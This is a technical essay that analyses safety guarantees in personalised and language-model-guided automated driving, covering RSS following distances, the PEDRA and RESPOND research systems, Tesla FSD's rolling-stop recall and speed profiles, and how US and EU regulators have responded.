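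If the language model picks a limit of 10 metres, the theorem holds for a car that stays within 10 metres of the centre line, regardless of what else is in that space. The simulated cars mostly stayed much closer, but their average distance after an aggressive instruction was roughly the distance at which they would touch the line of such a lane. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, define safety by the lane's actual edges, and their image model can change the assumed grip and visibility but not where the lane ends.

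The guarantee also may not carry over when the user gives a new instruction. The theorem assumes one fixed safe set and one fixed risk tolerance. If either changes during a drive, the starting condition has to hold again at that moment for the new values. This is an interpretation of the theorem. The paper doesn't discuss such changes, and in its experiments the settings change only between drives.

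Under this reading, requests for caution can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a car is 4 metres from the centre line with $e_{\max}$ at 5 metres, and the user asks for a more careful ride. If the language model lowers $e_{\max}$ to 3 metres, the car is outside its safe set, $\Psi$ is zero, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also stops applying if the model tightens $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 when the car's safety probability is 0.95. Loosening the limits never causes this problem, because a car that stays within 3 metres also stays within 5. An aggressive request therefore keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it. For cautious requests, a designer could keep the old limits in force until $\Psi$, calculated with the new ones, has risen above the threshold.

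In another experiment, the language model wrote the safety function itself instead of picking $e_{\max}$ for a fixed formula. The prompt required the function to be non-negative at the centre line and zero or negative at a distance of $e_{\max}$ on either side. Four functions written this way produced identical driving, which supports the claim that their shape doesn't matter as long as they describe the same safe set.

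Three points are not enough to establish that, however. One of the four functions, as printed, is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|e|}{e_{\max}}\right) - 1$$

where $e$ is the distance from the centre line. It meets all three requirements but is negative everywhere except exactly on the line, so no real car could ever be safe. This is probably a misprint, given that the driving was identical. The prompt also offers $\cos(\pi e / 2e_{\max})$ as a working example. With $e_{\max}$ at 3 metres, this function is negative between 3 and 9 metres, as it should be, but positive again between 9 and 15 metres. A car 10 metres from the centre line would count as safe. Checking the function at many distances, on and off the road, would catch both errors.

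Language models can also misread what a user wants. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, sort requests into aggressive, normal and conservative styles. Requests that only hint at a style, for example by mentioning urgency or discomfort, are harder to classify. Showing the model three similar labelled requests helps most with these. In this system also, a misclassified request can affect more than comfort, because the adjustable parameters include acceleration limits and the buffer around the car.

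In *SanDRA* (2025), the language model instead proposes driving actions, and a separate program calculates where the car and the surrounding traffic could go and checks each action against formalised traffic rules. If the model misinterprets an instruction, it may propose a bad action, but it can't change the rules used to check that action.

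## Personal safety margins with a fixed minimum

In the language-guided lane-keeping system, a request for more aggressive driving can widen the limits that define "safe". A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum distance that no preference can reduce. Users who prefer more space get it, and everyone else gets the minimum. PEDRA, a research system from the University of Delaware, uses such a minimum for the distance to the car ahead. It takes this minimum from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In simulation, PEDRA's cars still sometimes came closer than the minimum.

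### The RSS distance and the braking that goes with it

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with the rule not to hit anyone from behind. The worst case they consider reasonable is that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind needs a response time $\rho$ to react, accelerates as hard as it can during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if both cars can still stop without touching:

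$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_l^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_l$ that of the car ahead. The car behind accelerates at up to $a$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, while the car ahead brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests a response time of 1 second and values of 3.5, 4 and 8 m/s² for $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car behind covers 16.75 metres during the response time and speeds up to 18.5 m/s. It then needs 42.8 metres to stop, while the car ahead stops in 14.1 metres. The required gap is 16.75 + 42.8 − 14.1, or about 45.5 metres, compared with 27 metres under the "half the speedometer" rule.

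The distance guarantees safety only if the car also responds correctly when the gap becomes too small. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition that software can check now, paired with a "proper response" that keeps the car safe from then on. When the gap becomes too small, the car behind must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or more within the response time. It must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is too small.

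The proof covers the drive from one safe moment to the next. A car that starts with a safe gap can't hit the car ahead before the gap becomes unsafe. At that point, the gap is still just large enough for the worst case, so braking as required prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, to check the result for driving along a lane.

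### What RSS promises

RSS can't rule out every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others on a highway, where no action can stop a neighbour from driving into it. A car could avoid all such situations only by staying parked. They promise instead that the car will never *cause* an accident, if the assumptions hold. If all road users kept to the rules, there would be no accidents. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* contains a similar promise that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident".

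The safety guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. According to Intel's documentation, modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², well above the suggested limit of 8 m/s². With 12 in the formula, the required gap in the example grows to about 50 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. But a very high braking limit would make a car treat all traffic ahead as stationary, so they want regulators to choose reasonable values.

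The car also has to be able to brake as hard as the formula assumes. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.3, no ordinary car can brake at more than about 2.9 m/s², so it can't carry out a response that requires 4 m/s². *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies varying road conditions as a major difficulty for RSS, because values that are safe in all conditions restrict the car too much on good roads.

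Industry is still working on the assumptions about other road users. In May 2026, a working group at the engineering association IEEE published an amendment to its standard on these assumptions, covering more scenarios and more kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). The group has also written a guide to applying the standard, but following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the overall system, according to the group's page.

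### How PEDRA learns four margins

Tian and Shi (2026), in *PEDRA*, represent a driver's habits as four distances, to the front, back, left and right, which together they call a personalised safety envelope. The system works as follows:

1. People drive in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel for 5 to 15 minutes. From short stretches of each recording, the software extracts the smallest distance the driver kept on each side.
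2. A neural network learns to predict these distances. It looks at three time spans, from the last second or two up to the last 40 seconds, and condenses them into a set of numbers that describes the driver's habits.
3. A second network turns these numbers into four margins and enlarges them on any side where a separate risk index indicates danger.
4. The software raises every margin that is below its minimum. The front minimum is the RSS distance, and the rear minimum is 1 metre. On each side, the minimum is 0.8 metres or a quarter of the lane width, whichever is larger.
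5. It smooths the margins over time to avoid abrupt changes.
6. If another vehicle enters the envelope, the software calculates a threat level and adjusts the driving commands accordingly.

Like other demonstrations, these recordings may not match the driving style a person would choose as a passenger. The smallest gap in a recording also depends partly on traffic.

### Results on 220 routes

Tian and Shi selected three sets of recordings with clearly different styles, here called assertive, moderate and cautious. They combined PEDRA with Transfuser++, an existing driving model, and tested the combination in CARLA on 220 routes designed to provoke accidents. Their baseline adjusted the strength of the throttle and brakes using Driver2Vec, which summarises a driver's style in 16 numbers. An RSS violation rate of 0.1 means the car broke the RSS limits in 10% of the recorded moments.

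| | Transfuser++ alone | With Driver2Vec | PEDRA, assertive | PEDRA, moderate | PEDRA, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per route, all 220 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| RSS violation rate, all 220 | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.119 | 0.031 |
| Collision rate, 44 high-risk routes | not given | 81.4% | 85.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| RSS violation rate, 44 high-risk routes | not given | 0.285 | 0.303 | 0.160 | 0.073 |

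On the high-risk routes, the cautious profile cut the collision rate by 35% compared with Driver2Vec, from 81.4% to 53.0%, and the violation rate by 74%. Even with a single run per route, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference in collision rates. But the cautious car still crashed on about half of these routes.

Tian and Shi chose the 44 routes because Transfuser++ repeatedly crashed on them, so they are unusually hard. If the two sets of results come from the same runs, the figures imply that the cautious profile had about 0.16 collisions per route on the other 176 routes, against 0.19 for Driver2Vec. The relative advantage there is about half as large.

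Across all 220 routes, the cautious profile had 74% fewer RSS violations than the moderate one but only 4% fewer collisions. Many of these collisions may involve crossing traffic or vehicles at the side, where a following distance doesn't help. The results don't show who caused the collisions, so they can't directly test the claim that a car following RSS never causes an accident.

The violation rate is also limited, because some of the recorded violations may come from cars that were responding correctly. Under Hasuo's definition, a car that is too close still complies with RSS if it began the required braking in time.

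The assertive profile did slightly worse than Driver2Vec on the high-risk routes. The difference in collisions could easily be chance, but Tian and Shi treat the result as expected, because the profile reproduces a driver who accepts short gaps. That explanation conflicts with the idea of a fixed minimum. All three profiles have the same lower limit, yet the assertive profile's violation rate was four times the cautious profile's. A preference for short gaps could not cause that difference if the car always kept to the limit.

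PEDRA's score for how well it matches a driver is also a poor measure of safety. The score depends on the proportions of the four margins but not their size, so an envelope with every distance cut in half would still get a perfect 1. Tian and Shi consider scores above 0.7 a strong match. The moderate profile scored 0.873, but Transfuser++ already scored 0.723 without personalisation.

### Why the car can break its own minimum

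Tian and Shi state that the personalised envelope never shrinks below the RSS clearances. However, the envelope is the software's target distance, and the car can come closer. The published equations suggest several ways this could happen. The explanation below is based on an analysis of those equations, and Tian and Shi do not report it as a finding.

**The command need not enforce the margin.** PEDRA mixes the driving model's command $u_0$ with a safer command $u_s$:

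$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_0 + \lambda\,u_s$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises with the threat level, up to 1. Suppose the driving model wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safer command is to brake at 6 m/s². With $\lambda = 0.5$, the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s², while the RSS response with Intel's values requires at least 4 m/s². The car would brake hard enough only if $\lambda$ were about 0.71 or more, and the equations don't ensure this when the gap falls below the RSS distance.

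PEDRA also has an emergency brake, which depends on the time to collision. If a car follows another at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so the brake doesn't trigger. At 15 m/s, the car could follow 10 metres behind without triggering it, while RSS with Intel's values requires 45 metres.

**Smoothing comes after the minimum.** At each step, the new smoothed margin is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the margin just calculated. Suppose the required distance jumps from 20 to 40 metres because a fast car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The software first raises the margin to at least 40 metres, as it should. It then smooths the result:

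$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 40 = 24$$

The margin that reaches the controller is 16 metres too small. It rises to 27.2 metres at the next step and takes 11 steps (about 1.1 seconds at PEDRA's ten steps per second) to come within 2 metres of the requirement.

The delay matters less when the required distance changes gradually. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s and the car behind holds its speed, the smoothed margin falls short by at most 3.6 metres. The software could avoid this shortfall by applying the minimum again after smoothing, but that would not fix the mixed command.

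**The side and rear minimums are constants.** In a lane 3.5 metres wide, PEDRA's side minimum is 0.875 metres. RSS also has a formula for sideways distance, which depends on how fast the vehicles are moving towards each other. With Intel's values, two cars driving straight ahead need 0.73 metres between them, so PEDRA's constant is enough. If the other car drifts closer at 0.5 m/s, they need 2.1 metres.

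The rear minimum of 1 metre is easier to justify in ordinary following, where the car behind is responsible for the gap under RSS, but it is far too small during a lane change. A car that merges 1 metre in front of another at 15 m/s meets this minimum, but the following driver has less than a tenth of a second to react if the merging car brakes.

### Minimums that control the car

CARLA has its own RSS module, which intervenes more directly. According to CARLA's *RSS Sensor*, one part of the module calculates which accelerations RSS permits, and another can change the vehicle's commands to match, for example by braking. According to the same documentation, the car's physics and simple controls may still prevent the required response. In the simulator, the module also receives the exact positions of other vehicles, which no real sensor can provide.

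Hasuo recommends a design that switches full control between two controllers. A complex controller, which may be personalised, drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The safety proof depends only on the switch and the simple controller, whatever the complex one has learned. However, the proof covers only situations for which someone has written and proved an RSS rule, and Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort.

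Yang and colleagues, whose system reads road conditions from camera images, build the limits into the controller. It searches for the best command within an RSS-based envelope twenty times a second. The image model updates the assumed friction and visibility every 2 seconds, and lower friction tightens the limit on combined braking and steering. The envelope adapts to the weather rather than to a user's preferences, but a designer could let those preferences influence which command the controller chooses within it.

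Strict enforcement would leave less room for personalisation. With Intel's values, the minimum gap at 54 km/h is 45.5 metres, or three seconds, so a driver who prefers 15 metres and one who prefers 27 metres would both get 45.5. Only people who want an even larger gap would get a personalised distance. Hasuo cites another set of values, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², which reduces the minimum to 21 metres and would let the second driver keep their preferred gap. Tian and Shi don't give the values they used, so it isn't clear how much personalisation they meant to allow.

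### Testing with the learning switched off

PEDRA's design includes a loop that updates the driver's profile during the ride, but in the tests Tian and Shi froze all three profiles after training. The results therefore don't show how the car behaves while a profile is changing.

The closest evidence comes from versions of the moderate profile trained on 5, 10 and 15 minutes of driving. Their violation rates across all 220 routes were 0.134, 0.126 and 0.119. In one scene, the car had to pass a parked police car while two other vehicles approached. Transfuser++ on its own steered into one of them. The 5-minute version waited but hesitated after the gap opened, and the 15-minute version passed smoothly. More data therefore seems to help, but testing three fixed versions separately can't reveal problems caused by updating the profile during a drive, such as a margin that shrinks while another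 car is alongside.

The fixed minimums should carry over to online learning. The software applies them after the networks have calculated the margins, so even a badly wrong profile can't make the resulting margins smaller than the minimums. The later smoothing and mixing of commands would weaken this protection, as they do with a frozen profile.

The source of new training data is less clear. A person drove during the recordings, so the gaps reflected that person's habits. Once the car drives itself, the gaps partly reflect PEDRA's own decisions. If the loop learned from these gaps as if they showed only the user's habits, it could reinforce its own errors. Tian and Shi leave online adaptation, tests on real vehicles and adaptive minimums to future work. An adaptive minimum would need its own lower limit, or the user's habits could again influence what counts as safe.

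### Preferences only at low risk

A system can also restrict preferences by situation instead of by distance. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines rules, a memory of earlier situations and a language model to choose actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. It calculates a risk value between 0 and 1 for the vehicles around the car, and applies the user's preferences only while the larger of the front and rear values is below 0.75. At or above this threshold, it reuses an action that worked in an identical situation or lets the language model choose. If a stored pattern fits, rules limit the model's options.

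A user teaches the system by correcting its proposals. If the system suggests staying in lane but the user prefers to accelerate, it may store a rule such as "accelerate if the front risk is below 0.6". Chen and colleagues created a "Sporty" profile from about 20 decisions and tested it in 30-second episodes on a simulated four-lane highway. Average speed rose from 16.9 to 19.4 m/s, but the share of episodes without a collision fell from 100% to 80%.

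These percentages may come from only 20 episodes per setting, since all the published success rates for RESPOND in this simulator are multiples of 5%. With so few episodes, a difference as large as four crashes against none would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Twenty episodes without a crash would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of up to 14%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the threshold keeps personalisation from overriding safety-critical responses. If the software works as described, no stored preference selects an action while the calculated risk is 0.75 or higher. This limits when preferences count, but it doesn't prove that the chosen actions are safe.

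A preference can lead the car into danger before the threshold applies. If the front risk is 0.59, the car accelerates under the example rule, and the system doesn't decide again for another second. At 19.4 m/s, the car covers more than 19 metres in that time. By the next decision, the risk may be well above 0.75, and the car will be closer and moving faster than it would be without the preference.

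The threshold also doesn't account for vehicles alongside, because it uses only the front and rear values. A separate check blocks lane changes towards an occupied side. The description applies this check to the language model's choices but doesn't specify whether it also covers stored preferences, which can include moving left.

Some decisions above the threshold still depend on the language model. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules that filter the model's options, it attempted unsafe lane changes in 20% to 30% of high-risk cases. The filter is therefore important, but they don't prove that it leaves only safe actions.

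A stricter gate could calculate the highest risk that might arise before the next decision if the car accelerated as preferred, and use the preference only if that value also stayed below 0.75. Like a control barrier function, this would restrict how the car approaches the boundary as well as what it does beyond it. It would need a limit on what the surrounding drivers might do in that second, and a risk value that reliably reflects the danger of a crash.

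## Driving profiles on public roads: Tesla's rolling stops and later modes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), formerly labeled "Beta" and now "Supervised", is a driver-assistance system that lets the owner pick a driving style from a menu. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to intervene. Unlike the research designs, FSD does not learn its driving styles from the user, and Tesla has published no formal safety guarantee for them. But people have used FSD on public roads for years, which is not true of any of the research designs.

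### A rolling stop by design

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of early users a software release that let the car roll through some stop signs. The company described the function in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Seven conditions had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
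2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

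If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Otherwise it drove through at up to 5.6 mph.

At that speed, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 0.8 metres once the brakes act, so the function was not reckless as long as the software detected everything. But the fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the software detected, so both could be met with a cyclist in the intersection if the cameras missed the cyclist. The fourth condition also mentions only moving cars, so as worded, a car waiting at its own stop sign, perhaps with the right of way, would not have prevented the roll.

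Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. The filing calls the decision voluntary, and Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths linked to the function, but acknowledged in the filing that entering an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. An over-the-air software update, due in early February 2022, was to disable the function.

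Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because the software worked as its engineers intended. A proof that it always met the seven conditions would not have prevented the defect, since the conditions permitted rolling stops, which traffic law forbids. A specification with a full-stop rule, like the one in Karagulle and colleagues' stop-sign formula, would have excluded the rolling-stop function.

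A larger recall in February 2023 covered all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, which could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and disregard speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Unlike the 2022 recall, which concerned an option that drivers had to switch on, this one concerned the whole system.

### From a speed setting to "Mad Max"

Earlier versions of FSD let the driver set a maximum speed. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced this setting with speed profiles, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The five current profiles are Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla added Mad Max shortly after the first version 14 release, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", according to the release note quoted by Electrek. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the system can exceed the speed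 limit in the United States.

Each profile combines a speed with a manner of driving, so an owner who wants brisk lane changes but no speeding can't select both. The profiles also change between software updates, so a driver who picks one by name doesn't know exactly what the car will do after the next update. IT之家 reports complaints that Standard drives too fast and that Mad Max sometimes stays below the limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has ruled out bringing back the maximum-speed setting for now and says the company wants FSD to match drivers' personal preferences more closely.

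Version 15, which Tesla began giving to early users in November 2026, may include a first step in that direction. Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), a repost of a feature list, is the only source for the details here. According to the list, the car can slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows down there. This is a small personalisation learned from corrections, as in the Porsche study. If the car was above the limit to begin with, it has learned its driver's preference for speeding there.

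### What the US inquiries cover

NHTSA has several open files on Tesla's automated driving, but few of them concern a profile.

| Opened | Subject | Vehicles | About a profile? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Red lights, wrong lanes and other traffic violations | 2,882,566 | No | No reported upgrade, recall or closure |
| October 2025 | Questions to Tesla about Mad Max | Not given | Yes | No known outcome |
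| March 2026 | Failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver | 3,203,754 | No | Engineering analysis |
| October 2026 | Driverless Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | No | Decision on whether to investigate due in January 2027 |

The first inquiry began on 7 October 2025, before Tesla released Mad Max to the public. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports described cars running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic.

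Later that month, after drivers reported on social media that cars in Mad Max mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla about the mode (Claims Journal, 2025). This request was not a finding that the mode was defective.

NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and 4 media reports. The letter doesn't mention speed profiles. It lists violations involving red lights, lanes and railway crossings but not speeding, although its general wording about traffic signs could include speed-limit signs. Tesla had to fill in 33 fields for every incident, including the software version, the type of violation and whether the car had warned the driver, but there was no field for the profile the driver had selected. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested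 may record this, but the published documents can't show whether fast profiles lead to more violations than slow ones.

An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the opening of this inquiry but no later step. The visibility inquiry has moved further, to an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. When NHTSA opened that analysis in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

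The school-zone case concerns speeding that no driver chose, because a Robotaxi has no driver. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the case is based on a petition with three videos, and the agency has recorded no crashes. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or reject the petition. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline at around 21 January 2027.

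### The driver pays the fine

Under US rules, the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law even while FSD is steering and accelerating. A driver who gets a speeding ticket in Mad Max mode has to pay it, although Tesla decided how fast the car drives in that mode. The manufacturer can still be held responsible for a defect, as in the rolling-stop recall, even though drivers had enabled that function themselves.

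This division of responsibility assumes that the driver can step in. NHTSA's traffic-violation inquiry therefore examines whether FSD's manoeuvres are too unexpected for drivers to supervise effectively. Drivers have time to react when they see their speed creeping above the limit, but may not when the car suddenly moves into an oncoming lane.

It also assumes that the driver is paying attention. The version 15 feature list that Freedom Bunker reposted includes less strict driver monitoring in the faster profiles, without giving a reason. If the list is accurate, choosing a faster profile raises the car's speed and also loosens monitoring of the person who is supposed to correct its mistakes. Digital Trends reports that after a Tesla hit a police car in California in October 2026, its 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed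 that FSD was active.

In the research studies, by contrast, users mostly chose between rides or instructed the car. Few of the studies tested whether a person who had picked a driving style would notice in time that it was going wrong.

### Evidence from complaints and crash reports

Public roads provide far more driving than any simulator study. Mo and colleagues' 2,304 learning rides total at most 38 hours. If only a tenth of the 2.88 million Teslas in the traffic-violation inquiry each drove 5,000 kilometres a year with FSD on, they would cover about 1.4 billion kilometres. This figure is invented, but even much less driving would reveal events too rare to appear in a simulator.

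Road use also reveals faults that nobody thought to simulate. NHTSA found that several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there.

The same evidence is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Fourteen crashes could mean one per million kilometres or one per 100 million, depending on how far the cars had driven. NHTSA did not have that distance, so it asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off. Even with these figures, the crash rate would be hard to interpret, because drivers may use FSD on easier roads and may take over before the system causes a crash.

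Complaints are also biased when the driver has chosen the behaviour. Someone shocked by a car running a red light may report it to the agency, but a driver who turned on rolling stops has little reason to report one. Tesla had received no field reports or warranty claims about the function in the 15 months before the recall. This could be because the function was harmless, or because it was slightly dangerous but its users liked it.

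Much of the official record is also secret. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) identified further deaths in crashes where the reports listed FSD or Tesla's simpler system, Autopilot, as engaged. A report that the software was engaged doesn't by itself establish that it caused the crash, let alone that a profile did.

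### Should a car keep up with speeding traffic?

The best argument for letting a car exceed the limit is that a car moving at a different speed from everyone else creates conflicts. Suppose the limit is 110 km/h, but traffic in the next lane moves at 120 km/h with ten cars per kilometre. The number of cars that pass per hour is the difference in speed times the number of cars per kilometre, so 100 cars an hour pass a car driving at the limit, but only 20 pass one driving at 118 km/h. Fewer passing cars mean fewer chances for a driver to cut in or misjudge a gap. A similar argument applies to stop signs, where a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through may run into it if it stops.

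Tesla doesn't offer the American profiles in Europe, but its system there has had two related functions. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, one adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain or inaccurate, which deviates from current legislation. The other, Speed Offset, lets the driver set a percentage by which the car may exceed the limit. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, justified this margin on grounds of safety and traffic flow.

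The argument supports driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic, not faster. In the example, a car doing 130 km/h would overtake 100 cars an hour, the same number that would overtake a car driving at the limit. A mode that promises higher speeds and more lane changes can therefore create the conflicts that keeping up with traffic is supposed to avoid.

Higher speed also makes any remaining conflict more dangerous. Speed Offset originally went up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 12.7 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 22.3 metres from 45 km/h. Only the slower car could stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.

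Sweden's transport administration raised a broader objection, warning in a statement quoted by GoAuto (2026) that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine both the law and the safety benefits expected from automation. One speeding driver has little effect on the flow of traffic, but software on many cars helps set the speed that other cars match. According to EVWire, the Swedish government later supported approval if the safety case was met. The European Transport Safety Council still objected in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

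The traffic argument is plausible for small differences on a busy motorway, but it is weak on an empty road or a residential street, where there is no fast traffic to match and a pedestrian may step out.

### Changing behaviour that an authority has approved

In the United States, a manufacturer can add a mode such as Mad Max without prior approval, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. In the EU, an authority approves the system first. UN Regulation No. 156 governs later software updates and requires the manufacturer to run a certified system for managing them. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system or adds or changes functions of the approved vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the authority must extend it or grant a new one.

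Speed Offset is an example of approved behaviour that later changed. RDW approved Tesla's system in April 2026, after more than 3,000 hours of its own testing, according to EVWire. In October, Germany announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the offset to 10%. On 3 November, RDW approved the new limit, along with a reset to zero every time the car starts and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. In a 30 km/h zone, the car can now drive at 33 km/h instead of 45.

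Tesla Mag reports that RDW checked how the changes worked and found no adverse effect on the car's driving. RDW classed the changes as minor, so the approval remained valid, and informed the nine other countries that recognise the approval. The new limit is the same for every driver, so this decision doesn't show how an authority would treat a limit that each car learns from its user.

The remaining EU countries have yet to decide. They may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.
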